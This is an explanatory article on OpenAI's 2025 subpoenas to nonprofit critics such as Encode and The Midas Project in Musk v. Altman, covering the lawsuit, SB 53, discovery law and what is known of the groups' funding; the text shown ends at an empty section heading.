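# OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to Encode, The Midas Project and other nonprofit critics

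## How did a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI reach small nonprofits?

In August 2025 OpenAI began serving subpoenas on small nonprofits that had criticised its corporate plans or campaigned for AI laws. The subpoenas were part of *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought a year earlier against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. None of the nonprofits was a party to the suit. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to know who funded them and whether Musk was backing them. From one group, Encode, they also wanted messages about a Californian AI safety bill. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, made the demand public on 10 October 2025 and called it intimidation, while OpenAI described it as routine fact-finding.

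The questions OpenAI could properly ask an outsider depended on what it and Musk were accusing each other of in the lawsuit.

### The charity and its donor

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) later said in court that Musk pledged $1 billion, paid far less, and left the board in February 2018 after his co-founders refused him control. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, anything above it went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023.

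Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped the case the day before a hearing on whether it could go ahead. On 5 August 2024 he sued again in the federal court for the Northern District of California, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. By November he had added Microsoft as a defendant, and the complaint contained 26 claims, including antitrust violations and racketeering. The claim most relevant here was breach of a charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given his money so that OpenAI would work as a charity, and that its leaders could not now use the gift for private profit.

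The claim was urgent because OpenAI planned to restructure by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Musk described the plan as converting a charity into a business. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would survive, own shares in the new company and be among the best-resourced nonprofits in history. On 29 November 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the plan until trial.

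Others also opposed OpenAI's restructuring, including some of Musk's competitors. Meta wrote to California's attorney general in December 2024 that the change would "set a dangerous precedent", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

### Encode files a brief

Encode became involved in the case on 27 December 2024. It is a youth-led advocacy group with three full-time staff and, by its own count, more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. It works on issues ranging from deepfakes and children's online safety to the risks of far more capable AI. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

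Encode became involved through an amicus brief, a "friend of the court" argument from an outsider who does not become a party by filing it. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only Musk's request to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Encode took no position on his other requests, which asked the judge to bar alleged pressure on investors not to fund rivals, overlapping board seats with Microsoft, and self-dealing.

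Encode's argument about the restructuring was mostly about Delaware law. Directors of a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable purpose, and OpenAI itself had said that its primary duty was to humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the public benefit against investors' returns, and under the statute they owe the public no duty on account of that benefit. Encode also expected two safeguards to disappear. OpenAI's charter promised that it would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and help it instead. The nonprofit's board could also cancel all equity "if needed for safety", as Altman put it in 2022. In a press release, Encode (2024) added supporting statements from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

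According to the motion, Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode also told the court that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its counsel had paid for it. That statement did not cover who paid for Encode's other work. Still, it was signed and on the docket eight months before OpenAI subpoenaed Encode.

The judge accepted the brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another post there, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, reports that she later rejected a brief from former OpenAI staff because she found it unhelpful to the decision she was then making.

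### The bid and the ruling

Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the injunction on 4 February 2025. Six days later, before she had ruled, Musk's litigation lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from xAI and a group of investors to buy all the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion. The board unanimously rejected it on 14 February.

On 4 March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she criticized Musk's antitrust arguments, which rested largely on newspaper articles, but found the charitable trust claim more evenly balanced. It was undisputed that Musk had donated more than $44 million, but no contract or deed of gift set terms for the donations. There were only emails, including some in which Altman and Brockman reassured him about the nonprofit form. She called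 his chance of winning on that claim a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. She added that if a trust did exist, stopping a breach would serve the public interest, and she offered an early trial on that issue in the autumn of 2025. In a footnote, she observed that the bid undercut Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

Musk lost the motion, but the argument Encode had backed remained open. On 5 May OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. Musk's lawyers called this cosmetic and continued the suit. By late July the court had set a trial for March 2026, and the judge was complaining that both sides had "repeatedly over-litigated this case", as Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) reported.

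### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 9 April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims, its own claims against Musk and xAI in the same case. It accused them of unfair competition under California law and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both counterclaims rest solely on the February bid, which OpenAI called a sham. It alleged that the bid letter showed no evidence of financing, that the bidders had done no due diligence, and that even the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science-fiction novel by Iain Banks.

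OpenAI presented the bid as the latest episode in a "campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation" that it said Musk had run since 2023. It did this because it wanted a court order forbidding further misconduct, and to get one it had to show that the misconduct was likely to recur.

Outside groups could become relevant through OpenAI's broader allegations against Musk. OpenAI alleged that he had paired his lawsuits with a "carefully coordinated media campaign", which raises the question of who else took part. It also alleged that he had written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to get them to act against OpenAI, and accused him of "pretending to represent the public" in opposing the restructuring. It said that some of the investors behind the bid remained unidentified. If Musk had secretly paid a nonprofit to campaign against the restructuring, that would fit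 the pattern OpenAI described, and documents proving it would help OpenAI's case.

But OpenAI did not name any nonprofit as acting with Musk in its counterclaims, or mention SB 53, the California bill that would figure in the subpoena to Encode. A link to a group like Encode was therefore a possibility that OpenAI wanted to test, and it related more to the background to the two claims than to the bid itself. On 29 July Gonzalez Rogers narrowed a second possible route when she struck out 16 of OpenAI's 55 defences. One of them was "unclean hands", the doctrine that a person who has behaved badly in a matter cannot ask a court for help with it, which evidence of a covert campaign might have supported.

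Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing that they attacked speech the First Amendment protects, such as his warnings to the attorneys general. She refused on 12 August 2025. Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reported that he would have to answer for his press statements, social media posts, legal claims and the bid. The judge's reasoning was narrower than that list. According to Mealey's' *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025), she held that Musk's publicity for the bid was too far removed from courtroom advocacy to have the legal protection given to statements made in litigation.

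Once its counterclaims were secure, OpenAI had good reason to gather evidence for them. A week later, a man brought legal papers to Tyler Johnston's door.

### The Midas Project and SB 53

Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors whether leading AI companies meet their stated standards. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* credits the group with an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, that asked OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring. On 18 June 2025, it also published The OpenAI Files with another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project. Fortune (2025) describes this as a lengthy compilation of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) quoted Johnston in its announcement as saying that OpenAI's nonprofit form created "a fiduciary duty to humanity",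 an argument much like the one Encode had made to the judge.

At the time, both groups were backing SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by California state senator Scott Wiener. Encode was one of the bill's three sponsors, along with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that champions a bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists The Midas Project as a supporter.

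The law applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. It sets no safety standard for the models themselves, and the maximum penalty is $1 million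 per violation.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it without opposition on 28 May. He widened it into a transparency measure in July, then narrowed it on 5 September to meet objections, dropping a requirement for independent audits among other things. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 8 a day later, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. When OpenAI sent its subpoenas in August, the Assembly had not yet passed the bill, and Encode was working to get it through.

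### How a subpoena reaches a non-party

American civil lawsuits have a stage called discovery, in which each side collects evidence from the other and, by subpoena, from outsiders. A document subpoena orders a non-party, someone neither suing nor being sued, to hand over papers and messages. It usually contains a numbered list of demands, each called a "request for production".

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a lawyer for one of the parties issue and sign a subpoena in the court's name without a judge's approval. Judges once ordered each subpoena individually, and later court clerks issued them. A 1991 revision extended the power to lawyers as "officers of the court". The only check before delivery is that the other parties in the case must receive a copy.

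In discovery, a lawyer may ask only for information that is not privileged, is relevant to a party's claim or defence, and is proportional to the needs of the case. The wording of the counterclaims matters a great deal because it determines what counts as relevant. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments Concerning Proportionality* stress that a request must be both relevant and proportional. The proportionality factors in the rule's text, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, include the importance of the issues, the money at stake and how easily each side can get the information. Rule 45 also requires the lawyer to take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense, and a court can penalise a lawyer who does not.

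A recipient can object without going to court by sending the lawyer a written objection within 14 days, or sooner if the deadline for handing over the documents comes first. It then does not have to produce the disputed material unless a judge orders it to. The side that wants the documents can negotiate, give up, or seek an order to compel from the court for the district where the recipient must comply, which may not be the court hearing the lawsuit. Any order to produce the documents must protect the non-party from significant expense.

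The recipient can also ask the court to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. The court must quash or modify it if it would impose an undue burden or expose privileged material. A court can hold recipients in contempt if they ignore a subpoena.

### Associational privilege

The First Amendment gives advocacy groups one further protection. Alabama had demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state, and the civil rights organisation refused, incurring a $100,000 fine for contempt. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. Members whose names had previously been revealed had lost jobs and faced threats, and the justices reasoned that people will not join a group freely if joining exposes them to such treatment. Forced disclosure can therefore violate freedom of association even when no law forbids anyone to join.

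*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) extended the principle to discovery between private litigants. Same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, sought the internal messages of the campaign that had promoted it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in *Musk v. Altman*, blocked the demand using a two-step test.

The group resisting disclosure must first show that handing over the material would probably lead to harassment, drive members away or discourage new ones, or otherwise chill people's willingness to associate. In *Perry*, sworn statements from campaign officials that disclosure would change how they communicated were enough. The side seeking the documents must then show that its request is narrowly drawn, that it cannot get the information elsewhere, and that the information is highly relevant to its case, which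 is a stricter standard than in ordinary discovery. The court weighs the need for the information against the harm to the group.

The extent of this protection for an AI policy group is less certain than the test suggests. The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling in *Perry* to private, internal communications about campaign strategy and messages, and it did not settle how broad the group of people sharing them could be. Emails between a group's own staff about how to pass a bill are well within the ruling. It is less clear whether the ruling covers emails to legislators or to allies in other organisations. A donor list looks more like the membership list in *NAACP*, but the group would still have to produce some evidence that disclosure would deter its donors.

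## What did OpenAI demand, from whom, and what did it get?

OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin. On 10 October 2025, the day Calvin went public, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted an excerpt that he said listed every request for production. The blogger thezvi transcribed it in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon called the document the subpoena to Encode, but it refers to "You" and "ENCODE" separately, which suggests that the list comes from the subpoena to Calvin.

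### The nine requests

| No. | Documents OpenAI asked for | Limited to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any part Musk played in founding Encode | Musk |
| 2 | Outside involvement in Encode's lobbying, advocacy or public statements about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, the Future of Life Institute |
| 3 | Communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg, the Future of Life Institute |
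| 4 | Gifts, loans or investments, whether made or only considered | Musk |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution | No one |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No one |
| 7 | SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No one |
| 8 | Involvement in an open letter asking OpenAI for transparency | Musk |
| 9 | The February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI or its assets | Bids for OpenAI |

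"Musk" here includes his companies and anyone acting for him. OpenAI named two such people: Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

Most of the list concerns Musk and his possible allies, but some of those requests were broad. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). No. 1 therefore covered events three years before Musk started xAI. No. 3 would have covered an email about OpenAI between Encode and the Future of Life Institute even if nobody connected with Musk had seen it. No. 9 names no one, but it has the closest tie to the counterclaims. A nonprofit with no part in the bid would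 have had little to hand over in response beyond staff messages about the news.

Request No. 5, which asked about funders, was the easiest to satisfy and one of the most revealing. OpenAI asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the funding, so a single ledger of donors might have been enough. No. 4 already covered any money Musk had given or considered giving, directly or indirectly, so No. 5 added only the other donors. There is a case for asking about them, since a group may not know who is behind one of its donors, and a full list would let OpenAI check for itself. But the list would also have given OpenAI the name of every supporter with no connection to Musk.

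Request No. 6 covered all of Encode's campaign on the restructuring, including drafts of its amicus brief and its discussions with other groups. OpenAI already had its own governance records, as thezvi pointed out, so the new information would have been what its critics had written about the company and to whom.

No. 7 called for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". A clause about coordination with Musk follows, but the word "including" introduces it, so it gives an example of what OpenAI wanted and sets no limit. Calvin said the demand took in his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. It is easy to imagine messages that would fall under it:

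- a text to a senator's aide about how to word the protection for employees who report dangers
- an email asking a student volunteer to speak at a committee hearing
- a note from a former OpenAI employee on how the company handled safety incidents
- a memo on which parts of the bill Encode would give up to keep votes

Encode would have had to produce all of these even if none of them mentioned Musk. The memo would have been especially sensitive because OpenAI was lobbying on the same bill. OpenAI had written to Newsom's office asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI.

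Kwon replied that "all" is standard language, which the lawyers on each side then negotiate down. That is a fair point about the word, but No. 7 is so broad because its first half isn't limited to particular people. Nos. 1, 2, 4 and 8 also begin with "All Documents and Communications", and each covers only the involvement or money of particular people. OpenAI could have limited No. 7 in a similar way by keeping only its second half, on coordination with Musk over SB 53.

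The public learned of this request last. The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, and thezvi understood from that coverage that OpenAI was looking only for links to Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin waited to describe the rest until Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to overshadow the bill.

### The Midas Project's subpoena

Kwon also published OpenAI's subpoena to Tyler Johnston and stressed that it did not mention SB 53. Johnston said The Midas Project had received an identical one. Each was 15 pages long, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025).

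The demand to Midas was still broad, although it left out the bill. OpenAI asked about Musk and Meta, and about all of Midas's funding sources, including when and how much each donor had given. It also asked for every document about OpenAI's governance or structure, any change to them, and any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. Encode divided its time between the restructuring and legislation, but Midas's two best-known projects, The OpenAI Files and the open letter, were both about OpenAI's governance. The request therefore covered most of the work Midas was known for.

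Johnston said OpenAI was, in practice, demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI did not explicitly ask for such a list, but anyone with the documents could have compiled one. Field reported that The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and that Midas held private information about people who had signed the open letter. Handing over the documents would have shown OpenAI's lawyers what former employees had said in confidence.

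### Delivery

Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door on a Tuesday night as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) placed this in early August, so it was probably 5 August or, at the latest, 12 August. Either way, OpenAI's lawyers had almost certainly prepared the subpoena before the 12 August ruling that let the counterclaims go ahead.

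The deputy's visit became the best-known detail of the affair. Kwon said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual delivery company, that deputies commonly work part-time as process servers (people hired to deliver legal papers), and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon therefore thought the visit should not have surprised Calvin. Futurism, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that Calvin had received strange calls for several days before the deputy came. Both accounts can be true if Calvin did not realise what the calls were about. The encounter seems to have been friendly, as Calvin recalled giving the deputy a fist bump and wishing him a good night.

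In Oklahoma, a process server from the firm Smoking Gun Investigations went to Johnston's home on 19 August. Johnston, who has described getting a knock at his door, was travelling in California at the time. His roommate texted him at 7:07 p.m. that a man was there with legal documents. Johnston later received both subpoenas by email.

### The other recipients

By 20 October, at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. Besides Encode and Midas, Field named the San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants in the Bay Area; Ekō, which runs petitions against corporations; the Future of Life Institute; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST); and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). OpenAI also subpoenaed at least three people individually (Calvin, Johnston and Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president), for a total of at least ten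 subpoenas.

Tegmark received his subpoena in August, and the institute received one on 2 October. CANI's must have arrived by September, because The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* lists it among the recipients based on a San Francisco Standard report from that month. The dates for Ekō, LASST and the San Francisco Foundation are not public.

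LASST's subpoena, like Encode's, covered legislation. OpenAI wanted LASST's documents on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed, and on AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Unlike AB 501, SB 1047 did not deal with the restructuring, and it had failed months before Musk's bid.

OpenAI asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and demanded everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that it had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI therefore already had an answer to its main question, but without documents to support it.

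Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, noted that LASST, Midas and Ekō had filed no amicus brief in Musk's case, so Encode's brief could not explain why OpenAI had chosen them. Like Encode, however, all three had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of the groups on one of those campaigns, but Kwon gave a similar account. He said that OpenAI had subpoenaed organisations that ran campaigns "backing" Musk's opposition to the restructuring because it wanted to know who funded them and whether they had coordinated. OpenAI does not seem to have subpoenaed every prominent critic. The Tech Oversight Project, Midas's partner on The OpenAI Files, had not reported receiving a subpoena by 20 October.

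### The August order on the bid and Meta

While OpenAI was sending the subpoenas, it was losing a related argument in court. It already had permission to gather evidence about Musk's bid and was trying to use that permission to get evidence from Meta. TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid* reported that OpenAI's lawyers had learned of communications between Musk and Zuckerberg about possible financing for the bid. Meta objected to OpenAI's subpoena in July, and OpenAI asked the court to make Meta comply. OpenAI also wanted Meta's documents on "any actual or potential restructuring or recapitalization of OpenAI", which was similar to its demand to the nonprofits.

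Meta called the request overly burdensome. It argued that it had not joined the bid and that OpenAI should ask the bidders for any messages they had exchanged with Meta, according to Fortune (2025).

Musk's side also resisted. In a filing on 26 August, his lawyers said that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's wider demands were irrelevant to the current phase of the case, Malay Mail (2025) reported. OpenAI answered that its requests were targeted and covered weeks, not years. Musk's side said the bidders had mostly spoken to one another instead of writing, and OpenAI argued that this made it more necessary to question them under oath.

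Within days, a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who often handles disputes over evidence, ruled against OpenAI. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked further discovery by OpenAI into the bid. OpenAI would have to wait for evidence about the bid and any part Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it. The court had reconsidered its earlier permission after seeing "the discovery and potential discovery that OpenAI is attempting to drive through this opening", as quoted by Field.

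The order was therefore a postponement. OpenAI kept its counterclaims and could hope to return to the bid later. The order was also not a ruling on the subpoenas to nonprofits, although commentators have sometimes treated it as one. Calvin wrote, carefully, that the judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. thezvi treated the rebuke as an answer to Kwon's defence of the questions to Encode, but the order doesn't go that far. No court appears to have ruled on any of the subpoenas to nonprofits.

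The order would still have made the subpoenas harder to enforce. If OpenAI had to wait for evidence about the bid on which its counterclaims were based, it would have struggled to persuade a judge that it urgently needed Encode's emails about SB 53. Yet OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute with a subpoena about five weeks after the order. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, called the subpoena "quite broad", like those to Encode and others.

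### What OpenAI received

Encode sent OpenAI a formal objection and refused to hand over any documents. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had explained its refusal by saying Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI had "not said anything since". In his thread, he added that OpenAI had no legal right to the private communications it wanted.

Kwon's account differs. He said the exchanges between the two sides' lawyers were civil and professional, and that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to respond on the rest. He wrote that discovery was now closed and the matter was over.

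The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. If Musk had no connection with Encode, Encode had nothing to produce about his role in its founding or his donations, and its lawyer could say so. But it plainly had documents covered by the requests for all its funders and for messages about SB 53, so it had to refuse those requests. The lawyers may well have been in contact before or around the time of the objection, and OpenAI may then have stopped replying.

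After the objection, it was up to OpenAI to seek a court order, and neither Calvin nor Kwon mentioned any attempt to get one. Kwon did not say that OpenAI had received any documents from Encode, and he complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

It is less clear whether Midas handed over anything. Johnston found a lawyer, compared notes with other recipients and learned that he did not have to produce everything. Field reported that Johnston had so far avoided handing over all that OpenAI wanted. The other five groups' replies are not public.

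### Costs

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying would require extensive and expensive searches of records, and that asking a court to quash a subpoena would cost just as much. A written objection is usually cheaper than either, but a small nonprofit still needs a lawyer to explain that it can object and to draft the reply. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

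Midas's lasting problem was getting insurance. After the subpoenas arrived, Johnston tried to buy cover for legal expenses, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one told him the reason was the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, attributed the refusals to news coverage of the group's involvement in the lawsuit, so the publicity may have done as much harm as the legal demand. This is Johnston's account, and he has not named the insurers. If it is right, Midas would have to pay for its own defence in any future lawsuit, and it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before the subpoenas.

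## Why did OpenAI suspect Musk's money, and what is known of the groups' funding?

Musk had already privately asked Mark Zuckerberg about joining a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property (IP). On 3 February 2025, the day before the injunction hearing, Zuckerberg texted Musk to praise DOGE, the cost-cutting effort Musk was leading for the Trump administration, and offered to help. Musk asked whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk suggested calling him the next day. Fortune (2026) reported the exchange from court exhibits more than a year later.

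In August 2025, OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the takeover bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*, noted that the two men had been feuding for nearly a decade. Since Musk had approached Zuckerberg despite their public hostility, OpenAI could reasonably wonder who else he had called. But asking a rich competitor to help finance a takeover is weak evidence that Musk was secretly paying a nonprofit with three staff to write about Delaware charity law.

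### The case against Encode

Kwon's suspicion of Encode started with its amicus brief. He said Encode had sided with Musk early and had not fully disclosed its funding. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI".

There were other grounds for suspicion that he did not mention. In 2024 Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, which Encode co-sponsored and OpenAI opposed. In April 2025 California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying that Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer responded by pointing to charities, labour groups and former OpenAI employees who also objected to the restructuring, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.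 Musk had a motive to encourage critics with no stake in xAI, because they made his case look less self-interested.

A motive on Musk's part is weak evidence that he funded the groups. The nonprofits told NBC News that OpenAI had strayed from its mission (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). The restructuring gave them all the same reason to object at about the same time, whether or not anyone was coordinating them. Meta is an even less likely backer of Encode than Musk, because it had lobbied against SB 1047 and would have been funding a group that was trying to regulate it.

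Kwon also said that some of the groups campaigning against the restructuring were formed after Musk sued. That does not describe the San Francisco Foundation, founded in 1948, the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, or Encode, which was four years old when it filed its brief. It fits some of the smaller groups better. However, OpenAI's restructuring plans became public in September 2024, a month after Musk filed his federal lawsuit, so a group that started around then could have been reacting to either.

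### Competitors other than Musk

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had broader suspicions and wanted to know whether the critics' backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors. The Decoder quoted her as saying that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". An OpenAI representative had also suggested on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring that they were "funded by our competitors", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

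A group could truthfully deny taking Musk's money without answering O'Leary's question, because one of its donors might, for example, own shares in Anthropic or Google and never have spoken to Musk. Readers of a campaign against OpenAI could fairly want to know that. It would have been much less useful in court, because OpenAI's counterclaims were only against Musk and xAI, and an Anthropic investor's gift to Encode would not help show that Musk had made a sham bid.

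### The complaint about CANI

OpenAI pursued its suspicions furthest with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), the group behind AB 501, a bill on OpenAI's conversion that has since been amended. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal aimed at its for-profit plans* (2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer suggested that CANI was echoing arguments Musk had made in court. CANI denied any link to him. Its arguments did resemble Musk's, but this is unsurprising, since anyone trying to stop the conversion would argue that OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity.

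After trying to subpoena CANI, OpenAI complained to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign finance rules. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reported that the company accused CANI of breaking state lobbying laws and having hidden ties to Musk. O'Leary asked for an immediate investigation, alleging "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", the California law that requires lobbyists and those who pay them to register and report their spending.

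The lobbying charge and the Musk charge do not depend on each other. A new group could easily miss a filing whether or not a billionaire was secretly funding it. The complaint had an advantage for OpenAI because the commission can demand records itself, so OpenAI would not have had to persuade a judge that CANI's donors were relevant to *Musk v. Altman*.

Some of OpenAI's evidence was very thin. CANI's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, tutors people for the law school entrance exam. He lives in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI treated the name as a possible connection to Musk. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had called Gardner a "prop" used to hide an opponent's true identity. The owners of the house, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street and said that "Elon doesn't know anything about it."

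The explanation accounts for the house but does not show who paid for CANI's campaign. There seems to be no public report of how the commission resolved the complaint. Without a finding, the complaint is evidence of little more than OpenAI's suspicions.

### Encode and Midas

Encode's best evidence is the funding statement in its motion. Lying to a federal court could have brought serious penalties, so Musk very probably did not pay for the brief. A gift from him for Encode's general expenses could still have freed up other money for legal work. Encode has denied that Musk funds it at all, and Revanur called any suggestion that the group had another agenda "false and a distraction".

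Musk's lawyers had consented to Encode's brief, so they and Encode had at least some contact. That contact was ordinary, because Encode had to find out whether each party, including OpenAI, objected.

Johnston also denied that Musk was funding Midas. He wrote that if OpenAI had just asked, he would have given it "a simple 'man I wish'", The Decoder reported. Midas's income in the year before the subpoenas was under $75,000, which makes a large secret gift from Musk that year implausible.

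Even $40,000 would be a lot of money for an organisation with one employee, and might buy considerable influence. The figure also does not cover 2025, when Midas published The OpenAI Files, so it cannot show who paid for the group's best-known work against OpenAI. Johnston's denial covers that year, and nobody has produced evidence against it.

### What tax filings can show

American charities file an annual tax return, most of which is public. It gives their income and spending and lists their larger grants to other American organisations. Most charities do not have to publish their donors' names, so someone reading Encode's return could see how much it raised without learning who gave the money.

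The donor's records are sometimes more revealing. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person or family, must list its grants publicly, so a direct grant from the Musk Foundation to Encode or Midas should eventually appear in the foundation's return. A personal gift from Musk would not appear there. If the money went through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, the return would name the charity that runs the fund rather than the group. The absence of a listed grant therefore does not rule out funding from Musk.

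### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is the only subpoenaed group known to have received substantial money from Musk. He has given it at least $10 million, most recently in 2021. OpenAI had good reason to ask the institute about Musk, and some reason to ask other groups about the institute.

The dates considerably weaken the connection. Musk's last known gift came two years before he founded xAI and about three years before he sued OpenAI. OpenAI had not yet proposed its restructuring, so he cannot have intended the gift to pay for opposition to it. He might have kept some influence over the institute, as large donors often do, but showing that would take evidence from later messages or meetings, not just the old donation.

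The institute also makes grants, so Musk's money could have reached Encode or Midas through it. Its tax returns and published grant lists are the place to look for such payments. Even if the institute had funded either group, the institute would be the funder, because Musk's donations to it some years ago do not show that he decides how it spends its money now. To call the money Musk's, OpenAI would need evidence that he had chosen the recipient, attached conditions or given the institute new money for that purpose.

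A donation from Musk does not show that he directs what the recipient later does. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk testified in 2026 that he had given OpenAI itself roughly $38 million, yet OpenAI defended itself against his lawsuit.

A recent grant from the institute to Encode would still be relevant to Encode's independence. The two groups might have discussed strategy, but cooperation between AI safety groups is common and lawful, and it would not show that Musk was involved.

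### Ekō, LASST and the San Francisco Foundation

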